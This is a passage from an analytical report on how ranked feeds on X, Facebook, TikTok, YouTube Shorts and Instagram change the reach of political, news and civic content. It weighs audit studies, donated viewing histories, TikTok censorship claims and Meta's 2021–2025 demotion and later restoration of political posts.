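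Whether the ranked feed showed more civic content overall depends on how much of the news counts as civic. In the study's figures, liberal and conservative posts add up almost exactly to the political total, so "political" seems to mean posts that recognisably take a side. A local paper's post announcing a vote on rents might not qualify. News posts without a leaning fell from about 15% of the chronological feed to about 6% of the ranked one. Adding them to the political posts turns the rise that Gauthier and colleagues found in these recordings into a fall, from 61.5% to 56.5%. This overstates the civic share of both feeds, because some of those news posts must have been about football and the weather.

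Politics and entertainment also overlap. At least 8% of the ranked feed must have been political posts from accounts that the model classed as entertainment, because the other types of account did not post enough politics to make up the feed's political total.

A later audit also found that X's ranking increased political content. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* describes 1,120 accounts that browsed X from November 5, the day of the US presidential election, to November 28, 2024. Language models decided what each account liked and whom it followed, using 14 personas based on census and polling data. The agreement with the 2023 result is reassuring, but a language model assigned the persona of a retired conservative may not behave much like a real one.

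### What the first hundred posts leave out

Most users see mainly the top of the feed, but the method counts a post in 101st place as absent. It also covers only people willing to install an extension on a desktop computer, and many people read X on a phone.

The cut-off affects the two feeds differently. For someone who follows several hundred accounts, the latest hundred posts in chronological order might cover only an hour or two. News organisations that post day and night will always have something in that window, while a tenants' association that posts twice a week usually won't. Chronological order therefore favours frequent posters, and part of the fall in news under ranking comes from the loss of that advantage. An outlet could lose much of its share of the feed while most of its followers still saw its most popular story of the day.

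Small groups are also unlikely to have shared equally in the activists' gains. The median post in the ranked feed had 933 likes, against 40 in the chronological feed, and three-quarters of the ranked posts had at least 174. Ranking itself brings likes, so these numbers partly reflect earlier promotion. But a notice with a dozen likes would have far fewer than most of the posts that X was promoting, and the study's category of activists includes famous commentators as well as people organising local meetings.

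### Ranking changes whom people follow

Ranking also affects which accounts appear in a chronological feed, because it changes whom people follow. Gauthier and colleagues studied participants who had used the chronological feed before the experiment. After seven weeks, 14.4% of those moved to the ranked feed followed at least one political activist, compared with 12.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. That difference alone could be due to chance, but activists also made up a significantly larger share of the accounts followed by the group that switched. Conservative activists accounted for the whole increase. News outlets gained no followers from the switch.

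Because of the new follows, the chronological version of the feed included 28% more posts by conservative activists for participants who had moved to the ranked feed than for those who had never moved. People who switched from ranked to chronological did not significantly change the types of account they followed.

Subtracting activists' reach in chronological feeds from their reach in ranked feeds therefore understates how much ranking helps them in the long run. Some of the activists in a user's chronological feed are there only because the user first found them through the ranked feed, and switching off ranking doesn't undo its earlier effects. Gauthier and colleagues offer this as one reason why the 2020 experiment found no change in political attitudes, since its participants moved to chronological order after years of ranking and kept the accounts they had started following in that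 time.

### Calm politics and angry politics

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* found that accounts posting more about politics were less visible in the ranked feed, which appears at first to contradict the study of X. It used the two feeds of 806 US users, which another team had collected for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. The data come from February 2023, five months before Gauthier and colleagues began, when the platform was still called Twitter.

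The analysis matched 188 right-leaning users with 188 similar left-leaning ones and counted how many of these 376 people saw each account in each feed. A regression then estimated how the change in that number varied with an account's characteristics, while holding the others constant. It covered 2,667 accounts:

- Accounts with a higher proportion of political posts lost visibility.
- Accounts with a higher proportion of agitating posts, meaning posts that stir up conflict, gained it.
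- Verified businesses and government bodies lost visibility compared with unverified accounts. Paying for Twitter Blue made no difference.
- Accounts that often linked to outside websites lost visibility, more so than those that posted photos or GIFs.

Most of the contradiction arises because the regression holds the other qualities constant. Accounts that post more politics also tend to post more agitation, with a correlation of 0.61, but the regression compares accounts that post equal amounts of agitation and differ in how political they are. In actual feeds, where the two tend to occur together, the gain from agitation can outweigh the loss from politics. Political posts as a whole can therefore increase their share of the feed while an account that calmly posts about council business loses visibility.

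Facebook's 2020 results have the same pattern, with less political content and more incivility in the ranked feed. Ranking's effect on the total amount of political content differed between the two platforms, but on both it seems to have favoured hostility over political subject matter as such. That fits the argument that formulas rewarding comments help posts that start arguments.

The accounts that lost the most reach under ranking in the Twitter data were similar to those in the figures for X. The Associated Press appeared in 52 people's chronological feeds but only 12 of the ranked ones, and The New York Times fell from 56 to 23. The satirical site The Onion lost the most, so serious content was not the only kind to lose reach. The accounts that gained were mostly provocateurs, influencers, and accounts that post odd facts and funny videos.

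The link result matters to campaigns because petitions and donation pages are on other websites. The paper suggests that software designed to keep people on the site may have caused the loss. But the result is a correlation, and accounts that post mainly links may be duller.

The whole analysis covers only a little over two weeks, and a language model classified tweets as agitating from their text alone. Its labels matched a researcher's reasonably well, but not closely, on 200 of the tweets. The regression leaves nearly three-quarters of the variation in visibility unexplained. It also includes only accounts that at least three participants followed, which excludes almost every local group.

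### Left and right

Twitter's own study, *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), compared how far ranking extended the reach of different parties' politicians. Right-leaning content had the advantage in six of the seven countries studied, according to *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026). In the United States, ranking amplified Republican members of Congress more than Democratic ones, according to *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media*. The study did not find that ranking amplified extreme groups. The company has since changed its owner and its software, so these results describe an earlier version of the platform, but they show that the right-leaning advantage existed before Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022.

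Later studies also found a tilt to the right. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) used automated accounts to collect the first 50 tweets from each feed twice a day during the November 2022 midterms, and found a small but consistent skew towards right-leaning authors. In the summer of 2023, conservative posts were 19.9% more common in X's ranked feed than in the chronological one, compared with 3.1% for liberal posts. The 2024 audit with AI agents found that X amplified right-leaning posts for users on both the left and the right, and reduced left-leaning posts for users on the right.

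A feed can favour one political side without checking any account's politics. In the February 2023 data, right-leaning accounts gained visibility, but the gain disappeared once the regression controlled for agitation, verification and attention from Musk. Agitating tweets made up 30% of right-leaning accounts' output, compared with 22% on the left. Musk had replied to or retweeted 17% of right-leaning accounts and 4% of left-leaning ones, and his attention was associated with a larger gain than any other characteristic. Left-leaning accounts still lost visibility after these adjustments, so the analysis explains the right's advantage better than the left's disadvantage.

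*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* seems to conflict with evidence that ranking favours the right. It found that for 51 far-left volunteers, ranking amplified tweets from far-left accounts they already followed by 21.8%, with a margin of error from 5% to 43%. But much of the right's advantage comes from accounts that users don't follow. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* describes a test with 120 automated accounts during the 2024 campaign, in which right-leaning accounts benefited most from out-of-network recommendations. Ranking can therefore amplify the left-wing accounts that left-wing users follow while also showing them right-wing accounts they don't follow.

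In the study of X, ranking moved the overall mix of politics to the right, but it increased the share of both liberal and conservative activists. Liberal activists rose from 12.9% to 16.1% of the feed, and conservative activists from 8.4% to 11.0%. Liberal activists got the larger boost in Democrats' feeds, while conservative activists did in the feeds of Republicans and independents. A progressive campaign could therefore gain reach among likely supporters on X.

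### Why the platforms differ

Facebook's 2018 ranking formula and Twitter's 2023 formula both gave far more weight to a comment or reply than to a like, so the formulas may not explain why a ranked feed would show less political content. Facebook's 2018 formula probably made its feed more political than before. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* attributes the larger political share to the loss of many non-political Page posts that drew little engagement. The 2020 result is compatible with this because it compares the ranked feed with chronological order, not with the ranked feed of 2017.

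The pool of posts each feed draws from is a better explanation. X's ranked feed adds posts from strangers, so it can include political arguments from anywhere on the site that a user might join. Meta's platforms relied less on strangers' posts in 2020. Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, notes that the experiment preceded Instagram's shift to a heavily algorithmic feed in the summer of 2021, and calls the study "already historical". Repeating it today, or in a year without emergency measures, could produce a different answer.

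The platforms' users also differ. Political content made up nearly half of the chronological feed on X, but only about an eighth of Facebook feeds and a twentieth of Instagram feeds. The studies used different classifiers, but that probably doesn't account for a gap this large. A ranking model trained on the behaviour of people who argue about politics will predict more of the same behaviour. However, users' preferences do not explain why the ranked feed on X showed participants less than half as many posts from news outlets as the chronological feed, since roughly 70% of them said they used X for hard news.

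The account of Musk, X's owner, appeared in 94 of the 376 chronological feeds in February 2023 and in 179 of the ranked ones. The data cannot show whether the difference came from special treatment or from his enormous following and the replies he attracts. An experiment on Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, helps to separate an owner's influence from the effect of engagement ranking, because researchers supplied the ranking themselves. Northwestern University (2026) reports that over eight weeks around the 2024 election, engagement-based ranking systematically amplified contentious political posts. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) describes that ranking as similar to what most platforms use. Engagement ranking can therefore promote political fights without an owner's intervention. But the posts it promoted on Bluesky were hostile, moralising or emotional, which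 a notice about a rent hearing usually is not.

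## What happens to civic content on video feeds ranked by watch time?

TikTok, YouTube Shorts and Instagram Reels show short videos one after another, and viewing time matters more on these feeds than on Facebook or X. If ranking by attention favours entertainment, the effect should be clearest on these feeds. Having followers also helps a campaign less there. Particle.news' *Washington Post Study* summarises logs from more than 1,100 TikTok users, who got about 90% of their videos from "For You" recommendations and about 10% from creators they followed.

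Politics makes up a small part of most TikTok feeds, and news an even smaller part. It is much harder to establish that ranking is the reason. Some automated accounts that showed an interest in politics received a lot of political content.

### What people see

Journalists and researchers in Germany built a large collection of real feeds by asking TikTok users to donate their viewing histories around the federal election of February 2025. Wedel, Pfiffner and colleagues analysed the histories of 624 people in *Political content and news exposure of German TikTok users*. Political videos averaged 5% of what they watched in the two months before the vote, and the share rose as election day approached. Videos from established news organisations stayed at about 1% throughout.

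Stuttgarter Zeitung, a newspaper that helped collect the data, counted only videos with political hashtags and got 3.7% across 681 donors. Most donors said they were very interested in politics, and about 80% voted for the Greens or the Left Party. The average German user may well have seen less political content than they did.

An American study, *What's Political on TikTok?* by Greenfield, Wang and colleagues, got a much higher figure by asking users what they considered political. Between July and September 2023, 366 people each labelled at least 40 videos from their own feeds. On average, they called 16.85% of the videos political, but only 5.8% of all the labels were "explicitly political", and 9.9% were "implicitly political". When several participants saw the same video, they agreed on whether it was political in 78% of cases.

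Whether TikTok looks more or less political than Facebook therefore depends on the definition. Greenfield and colleagues cite an estimate that civic content made up 6.9% of Facebook feeds in 2020, while political posts made up 13.5% in that year's chronological-feed experiment. TikTok's share is below both figures if only explicitly political content is counted, and above both under the broader definition.

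### No feed without ranking

None of these studies compares the For You feed with a chronological one, so they cannot show that ranking reduced the political share. A feed in which 5% of videos are political would be amplifying politics if 2% of uploads were political, but halving its share if 10% were. The donated histories don't include the videos TikTok could have shown but didn't.

A random sample of recent uploads would be a better baseline than a chronological feed of followed accounts for measuring what ranking adds or removes. People use TikTok mainly to watch videos by strangers. A feed of followed accounts would also probably contain very little news, since Pew Research Center found that fewer than 1% of the accounts Americans follow on TikTok belong to news outlets or journalists.

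A viewing history also reflects both the system's choices and the user's. Wedel and colleagues found that most of the political videos people saw matched their stated politics, perhaps because TikTok steered them there or because they had lingered on similar videos before. According to notes on Snurb.info from a conference talk about donated German data, researchers likewise need to separate who produces political videos, what the software supplies and what users want.

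### Automated viewers

Automated accounts let researchers control the viewer's behaviour, but not the supply of videos. Ge, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok*, ran about 200 such accounts around the 2024 US election and recorded 217,064 different videos. Even the accounts that engaged only with news and politics were shown fewer than 0.3 news videos and about 1.6 political videos per session. *How candidates evoke identity and issues on TikTok* (2025), which also used about 200 accounts during that election, describes half-hour sessions. If Ge and colleagues' sessions were that long, a viewer who engaged only with news and politics would have seen one or two political videos in half an hour.

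The viewers' own indifference cannot explain this result, because they were not indifferent. But the system may have predicted their tastes partly from those of other users, most of whom probably wanted something else. Digital Content Next's *TikTok is not news friendly* (2023) summarises an earlier test with 60 automated accounts, in which TikTok also rarely recommended news, even to accounts that kept watching it. The shortage affects campaigners less than newsrooms, since Ge and colleagues' accounts saw far more election videos from ordinary users than from news organisations.

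Other audits found more political content. *Does the TikTok feed lean right?* describes 78 automated accounts with no party preference, which watched 561,000 videos before three German regional elections in 2024 and the federal election in 2025. Political content made up 4–10% of their feeds. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), about 9.7% of the content TikTok showed to one account was political. That account followed German political accounts and liked political posts. For an account set up in a similar way for US politics, the share on Instagram's Explore page was about 41%.

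The Instagram figure comes from a single account during a presidential campaign. It also describes Explore, which is a separate page from Reels, so it is weak evidence about how Reels handles political content.

### From the South China Sea to comedy

The most striking evidence of drift towards entertainment comes from YouTube Shorts. In *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts*, Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel (2025) started from 4,542 videos: some about the territorial dispute in the South China Sea, some about Taiwan's 2024 election, and the rest from general categories such as music and sport. A program opened each one in a fresh browser with no login or history, then scrolled through fifty recommendations. It did this three times, once for each viewing time: 3 seconds, 15 seconds and up to a minute per video. The full collection contained 685,842 videos.

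The original subject almost disappeared at the first recommendation, even with longer watch times, and most of what followed was entertainment. Among the general videos, politics fell from about a tenth of the starting set to nearly nothing.

Cakmak and colleagues interpret this as a bias against politically sensitive content, but their test is too limited to show this. The program treated all videos in a session alike, so YouTube had no sign that it preferred naval disputes to comedy. A real supporter of the tenants' association might watch a video about rents to the end and swipe past a dancing dog, and YouTube would use that difference to choose later videos. The study also measured drift from the original subject only for the two political topics. Recommendations that started from a video about beekeeping might have drifted just as quickly.

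The result is more informative about people who come across a political video by chance. YouTube did not recommend similar videos afterwards, so a campaign could not count on one successful video to lead viewers to its others. Cakmak and Agarwal (2025), in *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations*, analysed images from the videos instead of titles and speech, and again found that recommendations followed a different pattern after political videos than after general ones.

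Ordinary YouTube is harder to test in this way. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) point out in *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* that YouTube users largely choose their next video themselves, whereas TikTok users can influence their feed only indirectly.

### Cooking against politics

In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) created 68 automated accounts with set interests. The accounts appeared to be in the United States and browsed for about an hour a day. A language model checked whether each video matched the account's interests. The account watched matching videos in full, liked them and bookmarked them, and skipped the others after a second or two.

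In September 2025, 32 of the accounts watched 25 cooking videos and then 25 that took one side on a contested topic. Within days, about 70% of the videos in their feeds matched these interests, but nearly all of those were about cooking. Watching another 25 videos on the contested topic hardly changed this.

Another 32 accounts, eight per topic, started with only the contested topic but also watched and liked cooking videos whenever these appeared. Their results varied widely.

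| Starting topic | Videos on that topic shown to the eight accounts over 15 days |
|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat-earth theory | 735 |
| Vaccination | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

US politics soon filled roughly 60–80% of the feed, and cooking never overtook it. This is strong evidence against the claim that watch-time feeds always replace politics with entertainment. It is also hard to reconcile with the one or two political videos per session that Ge and colleagues found a year earlier. The likes and bookmarks may have given TikTok a stronger signal, and the studies may have defined political content differently.

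The comparison in the first group favoured cooking, so cooking's lead there is weak evidence of a preference for light content. An account interested in right-wing politics skipped left-wing videos but accepted any recipe, which gave cooking more chances to earn likes. Cooking also had a head start, and recipes may be more plentiful.

Climate change is the most worrying case for campaigners. Half of those eight accounts wanted videos supporting action on climate change and half wanted videos opposing it, yet together they saw only six such videos in two weeks. A rule against climate misinformation could explain this only for the accounts that wanted opposing videos. Pecher and colleagues see signs of suppression in how contested topics other than US politics faded. They also note that vaccination hashtags were about as popular as those for US politics, so a shortage of videos probably does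 not explain the difference between those two topics. But the accounts' feeds cannot show whether TikTok demoted these topics or its model predicted that most people would swipe past them.

### Which politics gets through

Election audits mostly measure a feed's partisan bias rather than how much political content it contains. Ibrahim and colleagues created new TikTok accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia every week from April to November during the 2024 US race. Partisan accounts watched up to 400 videos from one side, then spent six days on the For You feed. In 323 usable runs, accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.8% more content from their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos, which received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side.

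Because the accounts behaved alike, differences in how Republicans and Democrats use the app can't explain the gap. The gap also remained after the researchers controlled for likes, views, comments, shares and follower numbers. They could not fully rule out differences in the supply of videos, and they classified only the videos with English transcripts, less than a quarter of the total. Videos attacking the other party accounted for most of the gap.

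TikTok does not seem to have had a fixed preference for the right. In January 2026, Pecher and colleagues started four accounts with equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning videos. The left-leaning share of the partisan videos that TikTok then showed them rose from about 85% to about 90%. The sample is very small, and the researchers suggest that events in the US at the time may have made left-leaning videos more popular.

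German studies differ on whether feeds favour the far right. The 78 non-partisan accounts were shown more content from or supporting the Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a far-right party, than from moderate parties. Democracy Reporting International, which tested TikTok and Instagram before the 2025 election, found that both prioritised extreme right-wing content regardless of the user's interests. Wedel and colleagues found no such excess in their donated histories, but their donors were mostly on the left and had trained their feeds for years, so the histories can't show what TikTok offers a new user with no declared politics.

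*Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election* (2025) analysed 51,680 political videos and found that on TikTok, too, toxic and partisan videos consistently drew more engagement. The study measured how audiences reacted, not which videos TikTok recommended.

### How unknown campaigners find an audience

A feed that ignores who follows whom can also carry a campaigner's video far beyond their supporters. Stuttgarter Zeitung reports that before the 2024 European elections, people considered only the AfD successful on TikTok. The Left Party then gained a large, mostly young following with the "Reclaim TikTok" campaign. The University of Zurich's *Political content on tiktok* (2025) adds that left-wing influencers gained reach before the 2025 federal election. Influencers and other unofficial channels reached more people than politicians and parties did.

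This reach is spread unevenly among videos about the war in Gaza. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* describes an analysis by Radway and Edelson in which pro-Palestinian videos averaged nearly five times as many views as pro-Israeli ones, but the median pro-Palestinian video had fewer views than the median pro-Israeli one. A small number of pro-Palestinian videos must have reached enormous audiences, a pattern that suits a movement posting thousands of videos because it has many chances to produce one that spreads widely.

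Wide reach does not always reflect public enthusiasm. Ibrahim and colleagues report that researchers found thousands of bot-like accounts promoting Călin Georgescu, a surprise candidate in Romania's 2024 presidential election.

### Has TikTok suppressed political posts?

TikTok's record makes accusations of suppression plausible. Ibrahim and colleagues cite internal guidelines, reported by The Guardian in 2019, suggesting that the company censored topics such as Tiananmen Square and Tibetan independence. In 2020 TikTok apologised for what it called a glitch affecting Black Lives Matter hashtags. *TikTok users allege censorship, altered algorithms after Trump saved platform* (Jones, 2025) reports that users complained again in January 2025, when the app returned after a 12-hour shutdown in the US.

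The biggest dispute followed the transfer of TikTok's US business on January 22, 2026 to a new joint venture, which oversees the algorithm. Fox News reported that the former owner, ByteDance, kept 19.9%, while the software company Oracle and the investors Silver Lake and MGX took 15% each. Oracle's Larry Ellison has ties to President Trump. Within days of the transfer, users said TikTok was blocking or hiding videos about Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and about Renee Good and Alex Pretti, whom federal agents had shot dead in Minneapolis. According to Michigan Public (2026), California's governor and lawmakers in the European Union called for investigations.

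The company blamed a power outage at a partner's data centre, which it said slowed the app, interrupted uploads and made some videos appear to have no views (Associated Press, *Censorship questions for TikTok*, 2026). Reason (2026) noted that posts by the NFL, the American football league, reportedly showed zero views too.

In *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (Good Authority, 2026), eight academics tested the censorship claims by tracking public posts containing "ice", "alex pretti", "renee good", "trump" and "epstein", along with non-political words such as "recipe" and "oscar". Posts on all of these topics fell to almost zero on January 25, when the outage began, and posts on the Minneapolis topics recovered about a day later. Total views of political and non-political videos also fell together, which a ban aimed at politics would not explain.

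The outage is therefore a good explanation for the sudden drop and for some of the individual cases. Legum, Crosby and Sims (2026) report in *Social media as state media* that a law professor's video about immigration warrants was still "under review" after nine hours, but this happened on the day of the outage. The outage does not explain every complaint. Know Your Meme's *TikTok Political Content Censorship by U.S. Government Allegations* records one from January 21, before both the outage and the announcement of the deal, about removed comments such as "free Palestine".

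The researchers could not examine individual For You feeds or private messages. TikTok could also have hidden posts critical of Trump without changing the totals, if posts supporting him had replaced them.

*Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* covers part of that gap, because it compared the reach of opposing sides in April 2026, under the new owners. The researchers recorded the views of 2,753 videos from 67 accounts every hour. When they treated each hourly reading as separate evidence, the difference between the sides seemed overwhelming. But readings for the same video are nearly identical, and when the researchers assigned accounts to sides at random, the same method still found a difference 95% of the time. The difference between the real sides disappeared when they compared whole accounts.

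That comparison included 31 accounts on Trump and 25 on Israel and Palestine, enough to rule out only fairly large effects. The test might have missed TikTok favouring one side, even if that side's accounts outperformed the other's in up to about three-quarters of pairings. Only 11 accounts had videos about ICE, the subject of many of the January complaints, and that is too few to support a conclusion.

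A removed video gets no reach, however long people would have watched it, and complaints about removals have continued. In Talking Points Memo's *TikTok Doesn't Want Us To Talk About the News* (2026), the journalist Hunter Walker describes how TikTok removed a video about Mussolini's great-grandson, a professional footballer who excites far-right fans, and rejected an appeal. TikTok restored the video shortly after Walker wrote to its press office. Walker suspected automated moderation because the removal was so quick. The system may have misclassified reporting on extremism as support for it.

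## What happened when Meta turned political content down, and then up again?

Meta announced in February 2021 that it would show Facebook users less political content, and in January 2025 that it would stop limiting it, whereas outsiders can only infer whether TikTok holds political videos back. In the years between the two announcements, American news outlets lost about three-quarters of their reactions per post on Facebook, and Italian members of parliament lost a similar share of their views. Around the time of the reversal, both regained part of what they had lost. Meta's policy probably caused much of the fall, although no study has fully separated its effect from those of other changes to the feed.

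The case also complicates the idea that ranking by engagement reduces the reach of civic posts. One of the main ways Meta turned political content down was to give less weight to the comments and shares it attracted, which suggests that those signals had been increasing its reach.

### The comment bonus of 2018

In January 2018, Facebook adopted Meaningful Social Interactions, an objective that gave heavy weight to comments. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the aim was to improve users' well-being. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports from leaked documents that the company also acted because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site. After the change, people spent less time on Facebook, as the company had expected, but comments fell more slowly.

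Many publishers lost traffic in the first half of 2018. Compared with the previous six months, traffic fell by 53% at the community news site Topix, 46% at Breitbart, 13% at BuzzFeed and 12% at ABC News. These figures include visits that didn't come through Facebook, but more than a dozen publishing executives described the change as the final straw in their dependence on Facebook.

Posts that started arguments did better. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that a list mocking things white people often say had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its articles on animals and self-care struggled. A Polish party's social media team told Facebook's researchers that the change had led it to shift from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. The researchers heard similar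 complaints from parties in Spain, Taiwan and India.

The complaints from Peretti and the political parties match what a formula that rewards comments should produce, although Peretti had traffic at stake and parties that run nasty campaigns have good reason to blame the software. Facebook's data scientists reached much the same view, writing in an internal memo of "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content", including politics and news.

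Facebook made a first correction before it announced any policy of showing less politics. Its ranking formula gave a post extra points if the model predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. In the spring of 2020, the company reduced these points for civic and health posts because tests suggested that this slowed the spread of false claims. According to the documents, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change to other subjects if it lowered engagement.

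In the autumn 2020 experiment, Facebook's ranked feed showed people less politics than a chronological one. By then, Facebook had already stopped giving civic posts part of a reward that most other posts still received. Some of the gap between the two feeds may therefore have come from that policy decision, in addition to the temporary election measures.

### Taking the reward away

A month after rioters stormed the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, Meta product directors Stepanov and Gupta (2021) announced the first tests of reducing political content in *Political Content in Feeds*. They said users had complained about politics taking over their feeds. Facebook would temporarily show less political content to a small percentage of people in Canada, Brazil and Indonesia, and it added the United States a week later. It exempted official government agencies, so a city council's notice of a rent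 hearing might have kept its place in the feed while a tenants' association's appeal to attend the hearing moved down.

On August 31, 2021 the company disclosed that it was giving less weight to how likely users were to comment on or share a political post, and more weight to how likely they were to give it negative feedback. It warned publishers that their traffic might suffer. It extended the tests to Spain, Sweden, Ireland and Costa Rica, then in October to other countries that it did not name. On July 19, 2022 Meta said it had applied the changes globally, and called the lower weight on comments and shares "an effective way to reduce the amount of political content".

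Lars Backstrom, who oversaw the feed's ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive subjects like politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. Nieman Lab (2021) thought the new signals might lead to fewer hyperpartisan stories collecting "angry" reactions.

Facebook removed the ranking points for comments and shares only from political posts, which amounts to a demotion however Meta described it. Any kind of post would sink under such a rule, so Meta's success in reducing political content does not prove that engagement ranking had been favouring politics. Better evidence that comments and shares had been lifting politics comes from the 2020 experiment in which feeds became less political once reshares were removed.

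Meta did not say how far it cut the weights, and the amount affects which posts rank highest. In the invented example, the council notice beat the comic clip by 0.245 to 0.08 when comments had a weight of 15. If Facebook lowered the weight on political comments to 5, the notice would score 0.095 and stay narrowly ahead. At a weight of 3, it would score 0.065 and fall behind. An angrier post about the same hearing, with the same chance of a like but a 5% chance of a comment, would still score 0.17 at that weight. A partial cut can therefore drop the calm notice below the clip while the angry post stays above both. The added weight on negative feedback should counter this if angry posts are the ones people ask to hide.

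### The harsher experiment

Meta went further than its announcements suggested. The Wall Street Journal, drawing on internal documents, reported in January 2023 that Zuckerberg and Meta's board had grown tired of accusations of bias and censorship, and in late 2021 chose the most drastic of the options they considered. They told staff to demote posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible in the main feed. Election Law Blog reproduces a long extract from the article.

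According to the Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite ‘high and inefficient’ costs*, Meta tested demoting political content in the United States and Canada, and engagement with outlets such as CNN and Fox News fell by 40% to 60%. Views of publishers that Facebook itself rated as high quality fell more than views of outlets that users considered less trustworthy. Users disliked the result, and complaints about misinformation rose. Charitable donations through Facebook's fundraising tool fell in the first half of 2022. According to an internal analysis, demotion on this scale came at a "high and inefficient cost", and Zuckerberg ended it by the end of June 2022.

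The fall in donations is the most interesting of these side effects for campaigners, although it could have many causes. One may be that a rule against sensitive topics catches appeals for help with medical bills as well as arguments.

According to the newspaper's figures, quoted by Social Media Today, politics fell from 6% of views in the feed around the 2020 election to less than 3% by the time of the report. Meta did not dispute the broad account. It told The Washington Times (2023) that it had tested various approaches and ended with changes that "reduce politics, while giving people the experiences they want".

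Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because the starting figure comes from the weeks around a presidential election. Meta's February 2021 announcement now gives the political share as about 3%, but the company added that number in November 2022, after the reductions, so it cannot serve as a baseline. Meta's figures are far below the share measured in the 2020 experiment, presumably because that study defined political content more broadly.

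### Surveys, settings and the reversal

After abandoning the blanket demotion, Meta kept the milder one and added to it. Stepanov and Gupta report that in April 2023 the company gave more weight to surveys asking whether posts were informative or worth people's time. It also began using the comments under a post to judge whether the post was political, and tried to avoid showing several political posts in a row. The Washington Times (2023) reported that in November 2023 Meta was still describing the same mixture of survey answers and predicted negative feedback.

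Instagram and Threads began limiting political content in 2024. WHYY's *Meta is limiting how much political content users see* reports that users discovered in March that the apps had turned the limit on by default. It applied to recommended posts "likely to mention governments, elections, or social topics" that affect a group of people or society, but was not supposed to affect posts from accounts users already followed. Facebook's earlier change had lowered a post's score, whereas this one stopped the apps from recommending the post to people who didn't follow the account, unless they turned the limit off. That is a more serious restriction for an organisation trying to grow, and activists soon complained about lost reach.

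On January 7, 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, Meta announced that it would phase political content back in. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said it had proved "impractical to draw a red line" around politics, according to Engadget's *Threads and Instagram will recommend political content after all*. Users of Instagram and Threads could now choose to see less, standard or more political content, with standard as the default. Meta planned to introduce the change in the US that week and in other countries over the following weeks. Engadget described it as one of several moves that seemed meant to please Trump.

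Mosseri's practical complaint is sound, whatever the company's motives. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* sorted about 17,000 Pages and groups by their names, then used a language model to classify each post. Explicitly political Pages produced only 16% of the political posts, while news Pages produced 44% and Pages with no apparent connection to politics produced 31%. A company that wants to limit politics must therefore judge posts one by one, including those from hobby groups and churches, and it will make many mistakes.

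Under its current policy, last updated in September 2025, Meta treats political content "more like other types of content" and may recommend it to people who don't follow the author. Users of all three apps can adjust how much of it they see. "More like" allows for some difference, and the policy does not state whether comments and shares on political posts count as much as they used to.

### What happened to American news

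The largest study of the effects, *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, follows 40 national American news outlets from January 2016 to February 2025. The researchers collected 5.2 million posts and estimated how many reactions a typical post received in each period. Facebook announced about 400 changes in those years, too many to test one by one, so the researchers first used a statistical method to find the dates when the pattern of reactions shifted, then looked for announcements near those dates.

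From April 2020 to March 2021, a typical news post drew about 2,400 reactions. The number fell to about 1,190 after April 2022, 850 after October 2022 and 520 after June 2023, a total decline of 78%. Over the same years, reactions to 21 non-news Pages, including those of Walmart, Netflix and the NFL, rose by 78%. Reactions to the two groups had moved roughly in parallel before 2021.

The researchers also checked several other explanations. The outlets did not post less, and visits to a sample of their websites held fairly steady. The share of Americans who got news on Facebook rose from 28% to 32%. The 2024 election is perhaps the clearest evidence that falling public interest was not the main cause. News posts averaged about 3,250 reactions around the 2016 election but only about 630 between April and December 2024, and American interest in a presidential election is unlikely to have fallen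 by four-fifths.

The 78% figure overstates the fall from ordinary levels, because the starting period included both a pandemic and an election. The typical post drew about 1,550 reactions between March 2018 and April 2020, and the fall from that level is about two-thirds.

The comparison with Walmart and Netflix also fails to remove influences that favoured entertainment. It removes only those that affected all Pages equally, such as a fall in the number of Facebook users. Facebook was filling more of the feed with recommended posts in these years, and entertaining clips from famous brands are well suited to recommendation. News could have lost places to such clips even if Meta had not changed the weights on political comments. The study would correctly attribute that loss to the feed's ranking, but the political policy would not have caused it.

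The dates also don't fit Meta's announcements perfectly. The method estimates that the first sharp drop came on April 11, 2022, and almost certainly before May 22. Meta announced wider tests on May 24 and global use in July. The secret demotion of sensitive topics, which was under way in the United States that spring, fits the date better. But the demotion cannot be the whole explanation, because reactions kept falling for a year after Zuckerberg ended it.

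There is less evidence on the recovery. Reactions nearly doubled, to about 1,190 per post. The estimated start of the increase is December 9, 2024, a month before Meta's announcement, though the range of likely dates extends to January 12. The data stop in mid-February 2025, so the "recovery" covers about two months, which included Trump's inauguration and the first weeks of a tumultuous presidency.

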